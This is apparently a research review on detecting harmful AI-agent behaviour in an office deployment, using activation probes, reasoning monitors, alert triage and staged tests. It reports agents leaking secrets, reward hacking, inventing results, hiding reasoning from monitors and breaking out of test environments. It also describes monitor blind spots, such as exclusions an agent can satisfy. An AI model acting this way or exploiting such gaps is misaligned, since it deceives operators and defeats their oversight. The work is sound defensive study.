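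To understand the gap, Jiao and Anderson built matched pairs of trajectories for harmful content, which is visible in a request or an action, and for unsafe tool use, which depends on whether a call fits its circumstances. For example, paying an invoice is unsafe if the user only asked the agent to check it. In each tool-use pair, the messages and the final call were identical, and only the description of the tool differed. The classifiers' verdicts on these pairs were no better than chance, but a weighted sum of their activations ranked the unsafe trajectory above the safe one up to 94% of the time.

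The weights for harmful content and unsafe tool use were nearly independent. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, stayed near zero in most layers. As a check, Jiao and Anderson fitted weights to two separate halves of the pairs for the same risk, and the similarity reached 0.81 in one model and 0.87 in another. A monitor trained to find harmful text may therefore miss unsafe tool use such as the office agent's leak, in which every message is polite and businesslike.

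The probe's lead shrank on collections it hadn't been trained on. Jiao and Anderson trained it on five collections and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each collection in turn. The refined version scored 65.7, against 61.1 for the best classifier. The plain probe scored 62.6 on Qwen3-4B and 58.3 on Llama 3.1 8B, where it was worse than the classifier. An office's tasks would also be unfamiliar to the probe, so these figures are a better guide than 86.2. The results also don't show that the probe can give early warning, because the trajectories included the harmful action.

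### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended, for example by copying a remembered answer or exploiting a fault in the test. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open models on three sets of agent tasks.

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, compared a model's average activations on simple invented code examples and found a direction associated with reward hacking. To check what the direction represented, they looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests instead of in ordinary use. Goodfire reports that its probes catch hacks that monitors of written reasoning miss, and that the probes also work well on examples outside their training data.

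The signal seems to occur mainly during reward hacking. Goodfire says it accompanies the hacking and suggests using it to pause hacks in progress. The company also counts some early behavior, such as reasoning about hidden tests, as part of a hack, so even a signal at that point could be detecting a hack already under way.

Invented examples were enough to find the signal in this work, so a team without incidents may not need real failures to train a probe. But hacking was extremely common in these tests, so they are weak evidence about false alarms when misbehavior is rare. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* also found that a monitor in simulated household and shopping tasks needed information about the agent's surroundings as well as activations.

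### How early the signal appears

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tested probes on an agent's activations at several points in a run. They built pairs of tasks in which a single fact, such as a line in a policy, determined whether an action was allowed. Right after the agent read that fact, the probe ranked runs that later broke the rule above those that didn't 58% of the time, slightly better than guessing. After the agent had finished reasoning, just before it wrote the tool call, the figure was 94%. At that point the probe caught 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model, and also flagged 7% to 14% of the same actions when they were allowed.

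Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, found a similar pattern when one agent repeatedly asked another for a secret that the second agent's operator had told it never to share. The second agent often refused for several rounds and then gave in. The table shows how often a probe ranked a positive case above a negative one from the same scenario and round.

| Question at each call to the model | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
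|---|---|---|
| Will this call leak the secret? | 96% | 91% |
| Will the next call leak it? | 75% | 62% |
| Will the agent leak it in this round or the next? | 67% | 64% |
| Will the agent ever leak it? | 53% | 61% |

On new test runs with Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls before the model had written anything. About a quarter of its alerts were real. It also flagged disclosures that the rules permitted, so it was mostly detecting upcoming disclosures, whether or not they were permitted. In an office that legitimately emails customer data, such a probe would raise many false alarms.

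*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) offers one reason the warning is short. Agents that reason before acting decide to follow a planted instruction during that reasoning, not when they first read it, so there may be no decision to detect any earlier.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, report a much earlier signal. They studied an agent that met an obstacle, such as a missing file, and then either admitted failure or invented a result. Their detector ranked deceptive runs above honest ones 90% of the time, even without the last seven steps before that choice. But live monitoring can't use that cutoff, because nobody knows in advance when the choice will come. When they counted forward from the start of the run, the figure was 51% after one step and 80% after ten. The test used one model and five types of task, and half of the runs were deceptive.

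A probe that ranks cases well may still fail as an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe for planted instructions that ranked harmful attempts above safe ones 92% of the time. With a threshold meant to produce false alarms on 5% of cases, the probe detected none of the 38 cases that contained a harmful attempt.

False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks every tool call. If each of n checks has a false positive rate of p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run is

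1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the false-alert rate per call, is 5%, a run of four calls has an 18.5% chance of setting off a false alert, which means about 370 false alerts a day in the office. To keep the total within 20 a day, p would have to be about 0.25%. In Raghav's tests, the harmless runs were longer, with a median of 23 calls, and 59% of them set off at least one alert. A threshold that stopped only one harmless run in 20 caught just 26% of the leaking runs.

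### Monitoring written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. A monitor, usually another model, can read this text for signs of a harmful plan. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists the conditions for this to work. The model must need written reasoning for difficult tasks, the text must be readable, and it must reflect the computation that produced the action. The monitor must also catch harmful behavior, and do so better than a monitor that sees only actions.

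Recent measurements of how much reasoning reveals vary widely. In Fayyazi and colleagues' tests, a monitor that read the agent's reasoning did slightly better than the probe just before the tool call. In Raghav's tests with gpt-oss-20b, one monitor that read the reasoning ranked leaking calls above others only 60% of the time, and another did so 36% of the time, worse than guessing. A probe on the activations from the same reasoning reached 93%.

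The difference may come from the kind of misbehavior. An agent that knows an action is forbidden can reason about that in writing, but an agent that overlooks a problem won't mention it. Raghav notes that gpt-oss-20b's leaks, in which it copied a whole block of settings that included the secret, may have been careless. Similarly, the office agent might write only that it is attaching the working file for reference. Explicit reasoning about harm was often missing even in the deliberate attacks that Järviniemi and colleagues studied.

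Written reasoning can also become less informative when an agent has an incentive to conceal something. Fayyazi and colleagues told agents that someone was monitoring their reasoning and pressed them not to mention permissions in it. A combination of probes then ranked runs with false final reports above honest ones 88% of the time, while a monitor of the reasoning did so 65% of the time.

Developers report that newer models are harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes tests of a model released in September, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra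 was less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind also found its Gemini 4 Argon model harder to monitor than its earlier models, though the reasoning remained legible and informative.

Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can make the warning signs disappear while the misbehavior continues.

### What an operator can use

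The table compares the three sources. Probes have two rows because the access they need depends on whose activations they use.

| Source | Lead time | Access required | Cost | Labeled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | Sometimes several steps, but weak early in a run | Tool calls and their results | One model call per check | Not needed to start |
| Written reasoning | Usually the time between the reasoning and the tool call | The agent's full reasoning | One model call per check | Not needed to start |
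| Probe on the agent | Strong just before the call, usually weak earlier | The agent's activations | Almost none beyond running the agent | Harmful and harmless runs |
| Probe on a second model | Weak early in a run in *PreAct-Bench* | Tool calls, results and an open model | One pass through the second model | Harmful and harmless runs |

The methods differ greatly in how much computation and time they need. Fayyazi and colleagues estimate that their probe uses about a billionth of the computation of a monitor that reads the reasoning. Jiao and Anderson's probe took 40 milliseconds per trajectory, including the pass through the second model, while a safety classifier of the same size that writes out its verdict took 215. For the office, a judge that checked every tool call in 2,000 four-step runs would need 8,000 model calls a day. At that volume, false alarms may matter more than the time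 and money spent on the calls.

An operator that rents its model from a developer can't probe the agent's own activations. It may not get the full reasoning either, because competitors could train their own models on it and it can contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. If the developer provides only a summary, a monitor will miss anything the summary omits.

A model judge and a probe on a second model need only the agent's logs, so any operator can use them. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) adds two more signals of this kind. One is a set of 31 simple measurements of the run so far, such as repeated actions and errors. The other comes from querying the agent several times at the same point and checking whether its intended next action stays the same. This check requires extra model calls, and it could miss a careless agent that gives the same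 harmful answer every time.

Lack of internal access may reduce detection only slightly. Raghav trained a simple text classifier on the same labeled calls as the probe, using only the words in each call's input. On the Qwen3-32B test runs, the classifier ranked leaking calls above others 96% of the time, compared with 98% for the probe and 75% for an untrained model judge. Most of the probe's advantage over the judge therefore came from the labeled examples, which the office team doesn't yet have.

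Until it has them, the office team can start with a model judge and give it a narrow task. About 60 runs a day could leak customer records by email. In those runs, the mail system can hold each outgoing email while the judge reads the request, the message and the attachment, and checks whether the recipient needs all the personal data being sent. The judge doesn't have to infer intention. Even at the 14% false positive rate estimated for Gemma3-27B, it would raise about eight false alerts a day.

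## Alert fatigue in security operations

The email judge proposed for the office agent would raise about eight false alerts a day, and other indicators would add more. A new team can't know how carefully its reviewers will read these alerts after months in which almost every one proved harmless. Computer security teams have done similar work for decades. Many organizations have a security operations center, a group of analysts who review alerts from software that monitors for break-ins. Researchers have counted the alerts at one such center, interviewed analysts at others, and run experiments on the effects of false alarms.

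### Four years of alerts at one center

The National Center for Supercomputing Applications, at the University of Illinois, has more than 17,000 users and a security team of nine. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 115 million alerts that the center's network monitor raised between April 2018 and July 2022. The monitor averaged 134,738 alerts a day until August 2020 and 24,965 from December 2020, by which time the team had better rules and a system that automatically blocked some attackers.

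The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempts | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Correct alerts on harmless activity | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The automatic system dealt with 45% of these alerts. That left about 13,800 a day, or roughly 1,500 for each member of the team.

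Even the 0.01% figure gives too favorable an impression, because only three attacks succeeded in this period and one of them produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. The other two produced 12 alerts and one alert. The single alert, about an insider using the center's computers to mine cryptocurrency, was among 24,921 that day. The team caught this attack with a rule it had written after an earlier mining case raised no alert.

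Over the full four years, four of the 11 successful attacks raised no relevant alert. Account holders discovered two of them, and other people or tools found the rest. The monitor was good at detecting attackers who scanned other computers after breaking in, but it missed thefts of small amounts of data and a few phishing emails. The office agent's leak is similarly hard to detect, so the team also needs an easy way for employees and customers to report problems.

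Alerts can also go unread for a long time. In November 2021, an attacker got into one of the center's database servers at 3:42 a.m. The first alert came two minutes later, and about 1,100 more followed before an analyst cut off the server at 7:11. In the center's records of attacks since 2002, more began outside working hours than during them, but the team discovered most of the attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m.

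Yang and colleagues had only the network alerts from one center, whose network is unusually open to outside researchers, so the proportions will differ elsewhere.

### Correct alarms with a harmless explanation

Nearly half of the center's alerts were correct but harmless. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, found the same pattern when they interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centers. The title comes from a lead analyst's estimate that 99% of their center's alarms were false positives. But most of what analysts called false positives were "benign triggers", alerts in which the rule correctly matched activity that had a legitimate explanation.

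One analyst's tools correctly reported outdated versions of Java, but many customers kept those versions on purpose. The analyst also described a badly written rule that looked for the database command "drop table" and set off an alarm every time one customer sold a drop-leaf table.

The difference matters for agents because the two kinds of alert need different fixes. Suppose the office monitor raises an alert when an outgoing attachment contains more than ten account numbers.

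- **The monitor is wrong.** It has mistaken invoice numbers for account numbers, and the team can correct the pattern.
- **The monitor is right, but the work is legitimate.** The fraud team has sent 140 account numbers to a bank, as it does every month. A better detector of account numbers would still raise this alert. The monitor needs to know about the fraud team's task.
- **The monitor is right, and a safeguard worked.** A customer's letter told the agent to attach the records, and the mail filter blocked the message. Strangers probe an open network all day, so failed attacks there are routine. In the office, a blocked leak is a near miss that someone should read.

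If reviewers mark all three "false", the team won't know what to fix. Yang and colleagues also warn that these labels can make a detector trained on them less accurate. Labeling failed attempts as harmless may train the detector to ignore attacks, and labeling legitimate work as malicious will make it raise more useless alerts.

Often only someone outside the security team can explain a benign trigger. At one center that Alahmadi and colleagues visited, analysts investigated a flood of strange traffic from a new security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, although the networking team sat next to them. Yang and colleagues traced 573 days of apparent attacks to a scanner that a member of the security team had set up and not documented. Alerts about an office agent are easier to explain because an employee requested each run. If the alert includes the request and the employee's name,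 a reviewer can often resolve it with one question.

### How false alarms affect decisions

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) tested whether more false alarms make people worse at judging alarms. The study recruited 52 volunteers through a university's computing mailing lists, its security office and two security courses. Each volunteer played a junior analyst and reviewed alarms about "impossible travel", such as one user logging in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. A guide gave typical travel times and explained innocent causes, such as software that disguises a user's location. Volunteers decided whether to pass each alarm to a senior analyst.

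Each participant judged 50 alarms, plus two that served as attention checks. The researchers randomly assigned people to a set with 25 true and 25 false alarms or one with seven true and 43 false. They didn't tell participants how reliable the alarms were or whether their decisions were right. Excluding one person who failed an attention check left 25 people in the first group and 26 in the second.

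| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Precision of the alarms passed on | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Total time | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in detection was not.

Much of the fall in precision comes from the smaller share of true alarms. A reviewer who escalates 83% of true alarms and 21% of false ones has a precision of 0.80 when there are 25 of each. At the same rates, precision falls to 0.39 when there are seven true and 43 false alarms. The two groups also judged almost the same share of alarms correctly, 75% and 76% on average.

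The extra time is clearer evidence of an effect on people. Participants who saw more false alarms took an average of 21.4 seconds per alarm, compared with 15.6 seconds for those who saw fewer. Layman and Roden suggest that the slower group saw too few true alarms to learn what one looks like. One participant reported escalating many doubtful alarms so that no threat would go unnoticed. Alahmadi and colleagues heard of similar caution at companies that monitor other firms' networks, where analysts fear the consequences of leaving something out.

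The detection result offers limited reassurance. Average detection fell from 78% to 69%, although the median didn't fall. With only seven true alarms, one miss lowers a person's score by 14 percentage points, so a real loss could easily have gone unnoticed. The sessions also lasted only about an hour.

Other experiments do find that people detect true cases less well when those cases are very rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people handle 300 emails in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 20%, 5% or 1% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. That experiment was also small, with 33 participants, all students, according to the security software company Kaspersky. The 1% rate also meant only three attacks.

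Both results can be right if people cope when one alarm in seven is true but not when only one in a hundred is. The office's reviewers would be in the worse position, because at a 1% false positive rate, at most one in about 210 of their alerts would be true.

Training reviewers on alerts that include many real threats might help. In an experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012), summarized by Layman and Roden, one group trained on a set of alarms in which 52% were real threats, and another on a set in which 12% were. Both groups then judged a new set in which 32% were real. The group that had seen more threats in training caught more threats in the new set and raised fewer false alarms. The office team could therefore train its reviewers on a set with many staged leaks before they start on live alerts.

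Broader claims about alert fatigue often rest on weaker evidence. Ndichu and colleagues cite industry reports for heavy alert volumes and growing backlogs, but only a small subset of the 87 core studies in their survey tested a system in a working security operations center. They define alert fatigue by three things a team could measure: the share of harmless alerts that analysts judge malicious, the share on which nobody makes a decision, and the fall in accuracy during a shift. Neither the supercomputing study nor the impossible-travel experiment tracked the same analysts' accuracy for months, so evidence of the long-term effect comes largely from analysts' own accounts.

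### People who approve an agent's actions

Coding agents provide more direct evidence, because many of them ask a person for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. The company's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

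A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see whether people reject it. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent in a practice environment, and replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of this drop could come from differences between testers, if those who got through more requests were also quicker to approve them. The testers also had no files of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual.

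An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers rejected six that the check would have allowed, so adding human approval would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. The company was testing its own product, and it gives no rate of false blocks for this experiment. In the earlier post, Anthropic reports that the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

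People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. When the coding agent presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the rate doesn't measure safety. But it suggests a better design for the office than asking employees to approve every tool call. The company could ask once, before an email leaves: "This message sends 140 customers' account numbers to an outside contractor. Continue?"

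Many people stop the permission requests altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these permissions allow the agent to run any Python script, which can do almost anything a shell command can.

### Exclusions that nobody removes

Security teams silence noisy rules in much the same way, by adding exclusions, which are conditions under which a rule no longer raises an alert. For example, a rule that flags programs for reading stored passwords might ignore the company's antivirus software.

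*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traces nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. The maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. The paper estimates that 86.7% of exclusions remained in force after three years. The counts are approximate because software identified the changes, and a manual check confirmed about 83% of a sample of additions. The data cover only the public rules, and a company might manage its own copy differently.

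A long-lasting exclusion may still be justified, since the harmless program may still be in use. But the maintainers didn't seem to prioritize the riskiest exclusions. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the collection's only defense against an attack technique as on rules with backups, although the first group had only 71 exclusions.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions persist because analysts usually reconsider a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alert that would prompt them to review it. Also, someone is responsible for adding an exclusion when a rule becomes noisy, but no one is responsible for removing it later. In one rule, a maintainer excluded every program in Windows' main program folders and left a comment telling users to replace the folder with the exact programs they needed. The broad exclusion was still there three and a half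 years later.

The office team could make the same mistake. Suppose the design contractor also prints membership cards, so employees send it account numbers every week. The attachment limit raises an alert each time, and a tired reviewer exempts the contractor's address from the limit. Six months later, the agent sends the same contractor an email with 140 complaint records attached, and the monitor raises no alert.

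A narrower exclusion would cover only files in the card-printing task that contain just names and account numbers. The complaint file would still trigger the alert because it also contains phone numbers.

The team should also avoid exclusions that the agent can satisfy. In the SigmaHQ rules, an ordinary program could satisfy 64% of the exclusions based on file paths by using the right file name or a location open to any user. An office agent chooses its own file names, so if the team excludes files called "monthly_summary", the agent could give that name to a file full of personal data without meaning to hide the data.

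### Ranking alerts by risk

Security teams can rank alerts instead of silencing them. Reviewers read from the top of the list until they run out of time, and every alert stays on record. In risk-based alerting, a method popular with users of the security software Splunk, an alert's rank depends partly on other alerts about the same computer or user. Three weak signs on one computer may deserve more attention than a single strong sign.

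Companies have reported large benefits from risk-based alerting. One said its share of true alerts rose from 7% to 33%, and another said it had 80% fewer alerts to review. These figures don't include attacks that the new system missed. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ran the first systematic test. They reduced the method to five hypotheses about which alerts are riskier and scored each alert from 0 to 1 on each hypothesis.

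| Hypothesis | An alert is riskier if | Average weight | Office version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | its rule has a high severity level | 12% | Account numbers leaving the company rank above a large search |
| Accumulation | many alerts concern the same computer within about a minute | 24% | Many alerts in one run |
| Variety | different kinds of alert concern the same computer within about an hour | 44% | Different kinds of alert in one run |
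| Rarity | this kind of alert seldom occurs | 10% | The first alert of its kind this month |
| Irregular timing | this kind of alert doesn't recur on a schedule | 10% | An alert unconnected with a nightly report |

The final score is a weighted average. The researchers tested it on eight sets of alerts and measured the ranking by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

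Across eight sets of alerts, the combined score had an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. The researchers chose the weights for each set using only the other seven, so they didn't test the weights on the alerts used to choose them. Seven sets came from simulated networks, and the eighth came from a real company's servers, on which the researchers had staged an attack.

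A ranking with a good AUROC still leaves analysts many false alerts to read. In one set of 9,186 alerts, 44 were true. The top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of them, compared with about 29 when the alerts were ranked by severity. But that tenth held about 920, so an analyst would have read about 21 alerts for each true one.

Rarity and irregular timing did no better than chance overall. In the two sets with the smallest shares of true alerts, rarity measured over a day scored 0.99 and 0.40, so it can work very well or mislead. Yang and colleagues found that rare combinations of alerts marked all three successful attacks in their later period. That seems to conflict with this result, but their score added up the rarity of each different kind of alert on a computer in a day, so it also rose with variety.

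The office team can use this method on its first day because the team needs no labeled examples of its own. It can drop the two weak hypotheses, which changed the researchers' results only slightly, and rescale the remaining weights to 15% for severity, 30% for accumulation and 55% for variety. In this simplified illustration, severity is 0.2 for a low-level alert and 0.8 for a high-level one. Accumulation is the number of alerts in the run divided by ten, up to a maximum of 1, and variety is the number of different kinds of alert divided by four.

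| Run | Alerts | Kinds | Highest severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leak: large search, account numbers in a file, account numbers in an outside attachment | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| A script that repeats a failed search | 12 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| An email to a new supplier who isn't in the address book | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| The fraud team's monthly file for the bank | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.62 |

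The leak scores 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.3 + 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.62. Ranking by severity would have tied the leak with the supplier email, and counting alerts would have put the failed script first. But the fraud team's file sets off the same alerts as the leak, so they get the same score, and telling them apart requires knowing what the task was.

The result of 0.92 uses alerts from both before and after the one being scored, so a one-hour window delays each score by half an hour. With earlier alerts only, the average fell to 0.75, barely better than severity. Lacking later alerts matters less for a leak by email, because the email is the last step, so the run's other alerts have already occurred.

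To catch leaks spread over more than one run, the team would have to group alerts by file or recipient over several days. Uetz and colleagues tested no period longer than a day. They also didn't test whether analysts who use the ranking feel less tired or make better decisions.

### Letting an AI model review the alerts

A team could have an AI model read every alert and pass on only the serious ones. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, 225 of which came from an attack. For each alert, an AI agent could search the network's logs before dismissing it or passing it to a person.

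Five common agent designs missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. They often treated an empty search as proof that nothing was wrong. Four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which searches found no records. Asking the agent to review its own decision made the results worse. One design corrected 16 mistakes this way but changed 79 correct decisions into wrong ones.

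The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges the dispute. The judge requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to people.

The test was easier than it sounds, because two rules about failed requests to a web server had produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms, without an AI model. The new system's success is therefore weak evidence about how it would handle harder cases. The other five systems' failures are more informative, because they missed many alerts that a simple rule would have caught.

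If the office team uses a model to screen alerts, the model should close an alert only when it finds evidence that the flagged action was legitimate. For an attachment full of account numbers, the model would have to find the request that calls for them. If it found no such request, a person would review the alert.

Anthropic's automated check has a quick first pass that errs toward blocking and a slower second pass that examines whatever the first one flagged. When the check blocks an action, the run continues. The coding agent receives the reason for the block and usually either finds a safer approach or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the product goes back to asking a person to approve actions. At a false block rate of 0.4%, the office agent's 8,000 daily tool calls would produce 32 false blocks a day. That is more than its reviewers could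 read, but many would only require the agent to try again. The team would have to check that these new attempts were safer and not ways around the block.

### A budget, an expiry date and an owner

No published study has tested a full set of rules for reviewing agent alerts, but the evidence supports three.

The team should limit the office's indicators to a combined 20 alerts a day. If they exceed that, it should raise a threshold, monitor fewer runs or drop an indicator, because reviewers who hurry through a longer list are likely to miss more. The team should also keep some of the reviewers' time free for real cases, which can take long to investigate. At the supercomputing center, 65% of successful attacks took more than one analyst to investigate, and the average investigation lasted 53 days.

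Suppose the indicators flag 100 runs a day. Reviewers could read the 12 highest-ranked runs and four chosen at random from the other 88, and keep time in reserve for four more. The random sample checks whether harmful runs are being ranked too low. After 30 days, reviewers would have read 120 randomly chosen runs. If all were harmless, the rule of three would put the share of harmful runs among the low-ranked ones at no more than 2.5%.

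Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend giving every exclusion an expiry date, so that someone has to decide whether to keep it. The office team might choose 90 days. The monitor should continue to log the alerts it suppresses, so that a reviewer can read a sample before renewing the exclusion. If the team adds five exclusions a month, it will have about five to reconsider each month, starting with the broadest and those whose conditions the agent can meet by itself. Without expiry dates, the team could accumulate 180 exclusions in three years.

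**Each alert should have one named owner** who decides what happened, records the reason and meets a deadline. Alahmadi and colleagues describe how, in 2013, the US retailer Target's security team in Bangalore noticed a malware alarm and passed it to the team in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Attackers stole customers' credit card data. The team also needs a default for when the deadline passes. For example, if the agent tries to email 140 customers' details at three in the morning, the message should stay on hold until the alert's owner reviews it.

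## Testing indicators on staged misbehavior and choosing the first set

A limit on daily alerts keeps reviewers from being overloaded, but it doesn't measure how much harm the indicators would catch. The office team can't calculate a detection rate because it has no recorded incidents, and developers with far more traffic have the same difficulty. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI needs more targeted tests before it can confidently measure how many cases its monitor misses in open-ended real use.

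The team can instead stage failures in a safe copy of the office, with the same tools, invented customers and a mail system that delivers nothing. Before the first run, it should check that the copy is closed off from outside systems, unlike the exercises in which Anthropic's models broke into such systems. A tester can do this by trying to load an outside web page and send an email to a private address from inside the copy.

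### Four ways to produce a harmful run

The simplest way to stage misbehavior is for a person to play the agent. A tester searches the invented complaints, runs the script, writes the working file and emails it to an invented contractor. This works for harms that the agent never commits when asked. But people use tools differently from agents, so an anomaly monitor may react to the tester instead of the leak. To check for this, testers should also play out harmless runs and see whether the monitor flags them just as often.

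A second way is to alter records of good runs. *TrajAD* calls its version "perturb and complete":

1. Take a good run and change one step, preferably in the middle. The change might be a flawed piece of reasoning, a wrong tool call or a pointless detour.
2. Have a language model write the rest of the run as it would have continued after the change.
3. Label the changed step as the point where the run went wrong. Nobody has to search for it.

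For the office case, the team could take a run in which the agent saved only the number of complaints per topic, change the file so that it holds the full records, and let a model continue from there. In some continuations the model attaches the file to the email. The team can keep the ones where it leaves the file on the drive as near misses.

*TrajAD* made 31,742 faulty runs this way and paired each with its original. People checked 500 of the results and agreed with the type of fault in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%. The faults were failed tasks, wasted steps and work that continued when the agent should have stopped, and many of these would harm nobody.

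The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on these runs. Its macro-F1 for telling faulty runs from good ones rose from 70 to 82 out of 100. It correctly named the faulty step and described the fault in 54% of cases, up from 6%. But it still misjudged about one run in six, which is far too many for an office with 2,000 runs a day.

The researchers required models to describe the fault because models often named the right step without identifying what was wrong with it. Scores reached about 71.5% when only the step number counted. Altered runs can evidently contain clues unrelated to the fault, and an indicator can pick them up too.

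Automated auditing is a third way. In tools such as Anthropic's open-source Petri, one AI model invents situations, plays the user and supplies the results of tool calls, while another scores what the agent does. The office team could instruct the auditing model to try to get the agent to send customer details to someone who doesn't need them, in 500 attempts. Any leaks would be the agent's own behavior, unlike those produced by acting or editing. However, the auditing model tests only the situations it generates, and its simulated office may be unconvincing.

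The fourth way is to replay real tasks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists this alongside fixed tests of known risks, monitoring and adversarial auditing. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains the method. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write another. It then counts the unwanted behaviors in the new responses to predict how common they will be after release.

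OpenAI tested these predictions on about 1.3 million conversations. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a behavior that occurred 10 times in 100,000 conversations might have been predicted to occur 15 times, or about seven. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The replay would also have revealed the one new kind of misbehavior in that period, in which a model used a browser as a calculator and presented this as a web search.

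Replaying an agent's work is harder because each tool call can change something. When OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its employees' coding-agent runs, it had another model imitate the tools. At first, the simulated runs passed for real ones 11.6% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. The figure rose to 49.5% after OpenAI gave the imitating model the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to other sources.

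A team without logs could start from public conversations, but OpenAI found that these predict technical and agentic misbehavior worst.

Replay alone will produce few harmful runs. If the office agent leaks data once in 20,000 runs, replaying 1,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of producing a leak. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. For the office, replay is most useful for supplying realistic runs to alter.

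### Detection, lead time and the point of no return

The team should compare indicators at the same number of alerts per day, since a high detection rate at 200 alerts a day is useless to a team that can review only 20. It should use its old runs to set each indicator's threshold to produce that number, for example five alerts a day, before looking at the staged cases.

The testers also record the lead time for each case caught. They should report the median lead time for the caught cases and the misses separately.

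The most useful figure is the share of staged incidents caught before the irreversible step. Suppose an indicator catches 45 of 50 staged leaks: 30 when the agent writes the file, ten when it tries to send the email, and five after the email has gone. The detection rate is 90%, but the team could have prevented at most 40 leaks, or 80%, and only if the mail system can hold flagged messages. Otherwise it could have prevented 30, or 60%, provided that software stops the run before the agent tries to send the email.

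### What 50 staged cases can establish

If an indicator catches all 50 staged cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three (95% confidence). With 20 cases the upper limit is about 14%, and lowering it to 1% would require catching all of about 300 cases.

The uncertainty is wider when the indicator misses some cases. Catching 40 of 50 gives a detection rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%. A second indicator that catches 43 isn't clearly better. The team should run both on the same 50 cases and look at where they disagree. If the second caught five cases that the first missed, and the first caught two that the second missed, chance could easily explain the difference.

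Fifty copies of one leak with different customer names provide little more evidence than a single copy, just as repeated tasks add little to a clean record. Ten variations on each of five types of misbehavior test an indicator more broadly, but an indicator that catches all ten variations of one type could still have a miss rate of about 26% for that type.

### Holding back whole types of misbehavior

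If a team adjusts an indicator until it catches every staged case, the team learns mainly that the indicator can catch those cases. Holding out a random fifth of the cases for testing only partly solves this problem, because similar cases can end up in both groups. If the set contains ten leaks to a design contractor, the two held out will closely resemble the eight used for tuning.

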